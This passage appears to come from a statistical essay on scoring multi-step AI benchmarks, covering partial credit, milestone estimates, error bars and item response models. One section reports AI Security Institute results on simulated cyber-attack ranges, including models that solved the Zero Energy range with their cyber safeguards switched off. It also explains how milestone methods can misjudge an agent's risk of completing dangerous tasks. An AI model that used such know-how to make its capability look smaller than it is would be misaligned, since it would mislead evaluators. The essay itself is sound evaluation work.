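A score under a second credit rule can narrow the limits a great deal. Qwen3.5-27B earned 0.042 points less per question under the Vietnamese rule than it would have with proportional credit. This difference can't exceed 0.25 on any question, so at least 0.042/0.25, or 16.8%, of its questions contained an error. For every question with an error, three times the difference plus the share of statements the model got wrong is at least 1. That share averaged 0.074 across all questions, so at most 3 × 0.042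 + 0.074, or 20.0%, of them contained an error. The two published averages therefore imply an all-solved rate between 80.0% and 83.2%, without any assumption about independence.

### Solving the steps but not the problem

Systems can also do well on each step and still fail the whole problem. Gao and colleagues tested for this on CFE-Bench, their collection of 449 university problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in their February 2026 comparison, got an average of 66.0% of the required values right per problem and solved 59.7% of the problems completely.

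Gao and colleagues take the gap, typically five to seven points, as a sign that many responses make partial progress. That progress seems to have been limited. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 40.3% of the problems, and partial credit on those added 6.4 points to its score, so it got only about 16% of the values right on the problems it failed. One reason is that a problem with a single required value, such as the one about the block and the puck, can't earn partial credit. The final values are also a poor measure of how far a response got in its working.

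To examine the intermediate steps, Gao and colleagues divided each reference solution into short sub-questions with checkable answers, about 11 per problem. A model proposed the division and people reviewed it. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash the sub-questions from problems it had failed, one at a time, along with the full problem and the correct answers to all earlier sub-questions. It usually answered 80% to 90% of them correctly.

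If a system gets each step of an 11-step problem right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve only about 17% of such problems. High accuracy on single steps and frequent failure on whole problems therefore don't by themselves show that the system has special difficulty combining steps.

The researchers next asked the model for the final answer and gave it either one sub-question or a series of them, with or without answers. Sub-questions with answers always helped more than sub-questions alone, and the difference was largest for steps in the middle of a solution. One sub-question with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series without answers. The model gained much more from a correct intermediate result than from a plan, so knowing what to work out next was evidently not its main obstacle.

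Gao and colleagues conclude that models struggle both to derive intermediate results and to carry them forward correctly. The experiment doesn't separate these two problems well. Supplying an intermediate result saves the model from deriving it, but also makes earlier mistakes harmless and may hint at the method.

They also suggest that longer solutions give errors more chances to accumulate, but their step counts only weakly support this. On the text-only problems, the reference solutions averaged 10.6 steps for problems that Gemini 3 Flash solved and 10.9 for those it didn't. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the unsolved problems would average about two more steps than the solved ones. A few hard steps probably matter more than the number of steps. On problems with images, the difference was larger, 11.0 steps against 12.4.

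*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *compositionality gap* to measure this kind of failure. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. As the GPT-3 models grew, they improved faster on the sub-questions than on the combined questions, so the gap didn't shrink. It narrowed when prompts led the models to write out their reasoning, which current models do routinely.

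A system may also put less effort into a step when it is part of a larger task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) had eight models build towers from virtual blocks. The models could measure each block's height only roughly, but averaging several measurements gave a better estimate. The researchers tested skills such as measuring and planning separately, then simulated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task.

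Most models did worse than the simulation, especially when they had to gather information first. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. Conversation length didn't explain the loss. On a task that gave the heights and ended with building the towers, the two best models performed about as well as predicted. All eight models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss is out of date. The experiment is still a reason to distrust forecasts that multiply success rates from separate tests.

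### Failed steps and steps never reached

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fail a step and how often they never reach it, using a set of computer-security tasks in a closed test environment. The main task is meant to test whether an agent that has found a value still uses it correctly after performing several other actions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never found the value. It found the value in the other six runs and succeeded in five of them. An evaluator who saw only the totals might instead conclude that Flash forgets the value.

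In the logs, Flash seemed to confuse two kinds of network service. To test this, Shao and colleagues reran the medium-length version of the task in pairs, giving a short hint about the services in one run and a neutral message of the same length in the other. They later repeated the experiment unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
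| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
| Completed the task after finding the value, all runs | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

The hint confirmed the explanation for the older model. The newer model nearly always found the value without the hint, found it less often with the hint, and usually failed later in the task. Shao and colleagues didn't establish why. They limited each response to 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and this limit might do more harm to a model that writes longer reasoning.

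Estimating whole-task success requires both the chance of reaching a step and the chance of succeeding from there. A forecast for the successor model that used the older model's 98% chance of succeeding from that step would have been badly wrong.

### The milestone method for rare successes

Systems almost never complete some of the most important tasks in safety testing. If an agent has a 20% chance of passing each of four successive stages, it completes the task in 0.16% of runs, and there is a 94% chance that none of 40 full runs will succeed.

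Phuong and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024. The evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones, sets up the state an agent would be in at the start of each one, and runs the agent from there several times. The product of the milestones' success rates estimates the chance of completing the whole task. In the example, the same effort allows ten runs at each of the four milestones, and there is a 63% chance that each milestone has at least one success, which makes the estimate greater than zero.

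The product is accurate only if the success rate from a prepared state matches the success rate in a continuous run. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone estimates can understate the success rate of complete runs. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) cite this finding when they review the method's assumptions in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*.

One possible reason for an underestimate is that successes cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of understanding how a task works, and passes both of two milestones when it understands and neither when it doesn't. Separate tests will show a 10% success rate at each milestone, so the product is 1%, but the agent completes 10% of its runs. The method also misses successes in which the agent skips a milestone. Other errors make the estimate too high. A prepared starting state may be tidier than the one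 the agent would have produced, and the block-stacking models worked less carefully on a step when more work followed it. An evaluator with enough complete successes on some easier tasks can compare the product with the actual rate there before relying on it elsewhere.

### What forty failures can support

If an agent fails every run at every milestone, the product of its milestone success rates is zero, but its true chance of success may not be. On a task that Phuong and colleagues called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The reported upper limit on the chance that one complete run succeeds was less than 1 in 2,700. That limit applies to a single run, but an agent in actual use might try repeatedly.

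Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%. They count each try at a single milestone as an attempt, not each complete run. The answer depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

If the chance of success at each milestone is p, the probability of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so 8.8% is the upper bound on p at 97.5% confidence. Letting the chances differ across the four milestones wouldn't raise the upper bound on their product.

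If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. A sequence of 169 attempts has 166 places where such a run could start, so the chance of getting one is at most 166 times this probability, or just under 1%. The record therefore supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer calculation extends this to 185.

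If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs four successes in total, consecutive or not. At 8.8% per attempt, the probability of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in eleven, so the same 40 failures support the limit for only 10 attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if every failure resets the task, and about 16 million if progress is kept.

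Software agents usually keep some progress, because files, notes and open accounts survive a failed command. An evaluator who assumes a full reset without checking could declare far too many attempts safe. Both figures also assume that the agent can succeed only by way of the milestones, and that its chance of reaching a milestone is never higher than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. An agent that learns from its failures would break the second assumption, and an evaluator can't tell from the 40 runs whether the agent learns in this way.

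### The AI Security Institute's 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* counts the steps models completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that models at first couldn't finish. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. None of these runs completed all 32 steps, so only the step count showed progress.

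In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same budget, so about half of the rise from 9.8 to 22 steps came from the larger budget.

In the chain model, an agent has the same chance p of completing each step and stops at its first failure. The average of these step counts determines p, and p³² gives a rough forecast of how often agents complete all 32 steps.

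| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 63% | Under 1 in a million | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 95% | 22% | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Someone making this calculation in February would have expected full completions soon, even though nothing in the all-solved rate suggested them. The forecast looks somewhat too high in the last two rows, but ten runs are too few to be sure. An agent with a 22% chance of full completion per run would fail all ten about 9% of the time.

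The forecasts were probably high because the later steps are harder. The best run before April completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that these steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, or 43%. Counting all steps equally makes such a run look closer to the end than it was. Mythos Preview's average also combines very different runs. Three reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

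Later results on the same range show that completion rates can vary considerably among strong models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps, the same as the first Mythos Preview. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the counts can't show whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it can't sustain a long plan.

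Step counts gave much less warning of full completions on AISI's second range, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the first report averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third step. The same calculation would have given a full-completion rate of at most 2% to 3%. By May, the newer Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

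Success on the 32-step range also did not carry over to a harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the 32 steps in the July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, The Decoder reported. It then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a range with stronger defenses. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two newer models had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so a list of steps written in advance might not match the route an agent takes.

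## Reporting and comparing the results

A short table can show how a test scored partly correct solutions and how precise the results are. The one below gives results for Systems A and B, assuming each part asks for a number.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 problems of 4 parts | 10 problems of 4 parts |
| All-solved rate (95% interval) | 70% (35% to 93%) | 0% (0% to 31%) |
| Part score (standard error) | 70% (15.3 points) | 70% (3.3 points) |
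| Problems with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 parts solved | 3, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 2, 8, 0 |
| Credit rule | Proportional, equal weights | Proportional, equal weights |
| Guessing floor | About 0% for both scores | About 0% for both scores |
| Attempts per problem | 1 | 1 |

The row of counts is the most useful because a reader can use it to calculate both scores, as well as the result under any other credit rule that depends only on the number of correct parts. Accuracy alone doesn't allow this, as Nguyen and colleagues found with the Vietnamese exam. If tasks have dozens of checkpoints or differ in length, the evaluator can group the counts into bands, such as none, under half, half or more, all but one, and all.

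The counts don't show which parts a system failed, so they can't be used to apply a weighted rule. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every question, which here would mean the mark for every part. If a system attempts each problem several times, the report should also state whether scores are averaged over the attempts or a part counts as solved when any attempt solves it.

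### Error bars for grouped parts

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the test had used different problems of the same kind. If A's marks on the 40 parts were independent, the standard error of its part score would be √(0.7 × 0.3/39), or 7.3 points, and B's would be the same. But the designer chose ten problems with four parts each, so replacing one problem could change four of A's marks together.

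The problem is therefore the right unit. The evaluator first calculates a score xᵢ for each of the N problems, with mean x̄, and then

standard error = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

A scores 1 on seven problems and 0 on three, which gives a standard error of 15.3 percentage points. B scores 0.75 on eight problems and 0.5 on two, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Treating the parts as independent makes A's standard error less than half as large as it should be, and B's more than twice as large.

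Survey statisticians express the difference as a *design effect*, the factor by which grouping changes the variance. For problems with n parts each,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

where r is the correlation between the marks for parts of the same problem. With 100 problems of four parts and r = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 400 parts carry as much information as 160 independent ones. For A, r is 1 and the 40 parts count as ten. For B, r is about −0.27, because B misses nearly the same number of parts in every problem, and the design effect is only 0.19.

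Adding parts to existing problems therefore adds little precision when r is high. If r stays at 0.5, going from four to ten parts per problem raises the equivalent number of independent parts from 160 to 182. Writing another 100 four-part problems instead raises it to 320.

Correcting for correlated answers can greatly widen confidence intervals. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers to questions about the same rule had an average correlation of 0.90. The design effect was about 40, which widened a typical 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. This made it impossible to rank three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

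Whole problems can also share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic problems that includes many variants of each template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Qiu predicted the ratio between the two almost exactly from results on 15 other questions (3.49 against a measured 3.52), so a small pilot can show how many sources a test needs. The simple formula can't give a ratio above √10, or 3.16, for ten variants per template, so Qiu had to add terms for the limited supply of templates. When problems share sources in this way, error bars should be calculated with the source as the unit.

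*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for groups of unequal size. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds the products of deviations for every pair of marks in the same group. The software package *evalci* (2026) instead resamples whole groups at random and measures how much the score varies.

All these methods need a reasonable number of groups. For A, the usual 95% interval around the part score would run from 35% to 105%, though a score can't exceed 100%. For B's all-solved rate, the usual standard error is zero, though ten failures don't prove that B could never solve a problem. The intervals in the table avoid this by using exact binomial calculations. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which group-based standard errors tend to be too small.

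### Variation between runs

A system's score can also vary between runs on the same problems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two kinds of agent software on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each of 12 configurations ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero, with one model's scores ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%.

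The standard deviation between repeats was often around 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. These tasks are pass or fail, so the figures apply most directly to all-solved rates.

More attempts reduce only some of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of variance for a test with M tasks and k attempts at each:

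variance of the score = (τ² + σ²/k) / M

Here τ² is the variance in the system's true chance of success from task to task, and σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same task. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym software, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that τ² and σ² are both about 0.11. The standard error is then 2.1 points with one attempt per task, 1.6 with five and 1.5 with unlimited attempts. After a few attempts per task, adding tasks therefore reduces the standard error more than adding attempts.

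This calculation treats the 500 tasks as a sample of a wider population. If the claim is only about those 500 tasks, τ² drops out, and five attempts reduce the standard error from 1.5 to 0.7 points.

An agent's score also varies with the software around the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from 22 benchmarks, including SciCode. It rated the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, with higher values when real differences between the things being ranked outweigh irrelevant variation. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in particular software, and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because so few kinds of software had been tried. A report on an agent should therefore name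 the software and not present the score as a property of the model alone.

### Comparing two systems on the same problems

When two systems take the same test, the evaluator should compare them problem by problem. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a system on the same ten problems, with these numbers of parts right out of four:

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Part score |
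|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| New version | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +10 points |

The standard errors of the two part scores are 11.3 and 11.1 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of 15.8 points. But the same problems are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Applying the formula to the ten differences gives a standard error of 5.5 points, which makes the comparison almost three times as precise. The 95% interval for the improvement still runs from −2.5 to 22.5 points, so the developer can't be sure that the new version is better.

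When two systems are compared by their all-solved rates, the only evidence of a difference comes from problems that one system solved and the other did not. The new version gained problems 4 and 5 and lost problem 3, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger for systems A and B, because A solved seven problems that B did not, and B solved none that A did not. If each of those seven problems were equally likely to favor either system, all seven would favor the same one only 1.6% of the time.

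Grouping also matters when comparing two models, but the relevant correlation is between their score differences on questions in the same group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighboring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 14 subject areas. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that was enough to nearly double the variance of the estimated gap. For one pair, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, grouping multiplied the variance by 31.5.

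A leaderboard of fifteen models allows 105 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about five pairs would still show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The *evalci* package adjusts for this by testing all the pairs together, including those that would not have been chosen for reporting.

### Consistency checks

Readers can find some errors in a report with simple arithmetic. The counts should add up to the number of attempts and reproduce both the all-solved rate and the part score. If both use the same marks for the parts, the all-solved rate can't exceed the part score and should lie within the limits implied by it. A part score well below the guessing floor suggests a fault in the marking or in how the program extracts answers.

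*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) has 105 scenes in which a model experiments with simulated objects to answer questions about mechanics. Its graded correctness is supposed to give partial credit, so it would normally be at least as high as accuracy, but it is lower for four of the seven models. GLM-5, for example, has an accuracy of 45.2% but a graded correctness of only 0.351. GPT-5.5 has the expected order, with an accuracy of 50.0% and a graded correctness of 0.583.

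This happens because the figures measure different things. According to Chan and colleagues, GLM-5 often gives a correct final value but misses intermediate answers, which count only toward the graded figure. Their pass rule also accepts any answer that the reference answer contains. One scene asks for a disk's speed and energy at two times, and its reference answer is a list of four numbers. A model that submitted one of the four would pass the scene but earn only a quarter of the graded credit. The accuracy is therefore not the share of scenes solved completely, and subtracting it from the graded score doesn't give the credit for partial solutions.

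A percentage can also show that a score covers a different number of problems than expected. PhysMent reports 40.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the smallest budget of steps. One attempt at each of 105 scenes could not give this score, since 42 successes would give 40.0% and 43 would give 41.0%. However, 45 successes in 111 scenes would give 40.5%, so some of the scores may cover a different number of scenes.

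If marks are available for each part, the evaluator can check whether systems that do well overall also tend to do better on each part. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of test results, a question's marks shouldn't correlate negatively with the total. A part that weak systems pass and strong ones fail is therefore worth checking for an error in the answer key.

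### The partial credit model

*Item response theory* estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two. Masters (1982), in *A rasch model for partial credit scoring*, extended it to questions with several possible scores. If P(k) is the probability that a system with ability θ gets a score of k on a problem, the partial credit model assumes

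log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δₖ

Each problem has its own values of δ, called *step difficulties*, one for each step up in score. The step difficulty δₖ is the ability at which scores of k − 1 and k are equally likely. Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that δ₂ should not be read as the difficulty of part (b).

To see why, suppose a system with ability 0 has an independent 50% chance of getting each part of a two-part problem right. It scores 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula gives step difficulties of −0.69 and +0.69, although the parts are equally hard. If errors cluster, as they do for System A, the probabilities might instead be 45%, 10% and 45%. The step difficulties would then be +1.50 and −1.50. The second step looks much easier than the first because few attempts end with exactly one part right, even though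 the parts are still equally hard. *Disordered Steps?* describes the same pattern in a mathematics examination marked from 0 to 9, where candidates got extreme marks more often than intermediate ones.

The simpler approach of treating each part as a separate question in a Rasch model assumes that, for a system of known ability, success at (a) doesn't change the chance of success at (b). Chains and shared misreadings violate this assumption, and the model then overstates its precision, as the 7.3-point standard error did for System A. The partial credit model avoids the assumption within a problem by using only the total for that problem, and Verhelst and Verstralen show that it suits sums of dependent parts. Describing how a system works through a chain requires a different model, whose parameters govern the chance of passing each step among all attempts that reached it.

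### Item response models on AI benchmarks

The partial credit model itself seems to be rare in tests of AI reasoning. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applied it to survey answers that language models generated, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used a closely related model to study how strictly language models and people rate summaries.

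The most developed use of item response theory with partial scores is probably in GIM, the set of 820 reasoning problems. Patel and colleagues fitted an item response model to the scores of 53 configurations, each an AI model with a particular thinking budget. Each problem has one parameter for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. The item response model uses the score for the whole problem, so it doesn't assume that the criteria within a problem are independent.

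The statistical model's ability estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with simple averages, so the model was useful mainly where the averages weren't comparable. Judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, and the model corrects for this. It also treats empty or cut-off responses as missing instead of wrong. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3% of its responses at the highest thinking budget, which put its raw average there below its average at the next lower budget. The statistical model reversed that order. Treating the lost responses as missing is reasonable if the test's infrastructure caused the failures. If users would also get those empty responses, it overstates the system's performance.

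Another use is to shorten a test. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose the most informative criteria for a set of financial tasks and needed 49 criteria instead of 131 to reach their target agreement with the full ranking. They warn that estimates of how sharply each criterion separates systems are weak when few systems have taken the test. Jiang and colleagues, cited in *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), found that 30 test takers are too few to recover the properties of questions well. A partial credit model for 100 four-part problems has 400 step difficulties to estimate, and 20 systems would provide only five problem scores per difficulty.

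If every system takes every problem under the same judge, the partial credit model can't change the ranking by total parts solved. In its formula, ability affects the probability of a set of results only through the total score, so systems with equal totals, such as A and B with 28 parts each, get equal ability estimates. The model is worth the effort when systems have taken different sets of problems, when different judges marked their answers, or when an evaluator wants to link an old version of a test to a new one, provided that enough systems have taken the test to estimate the model's parameters. Otherwise, readers learn more from the averages and the row of counts, which take far less work to produce.
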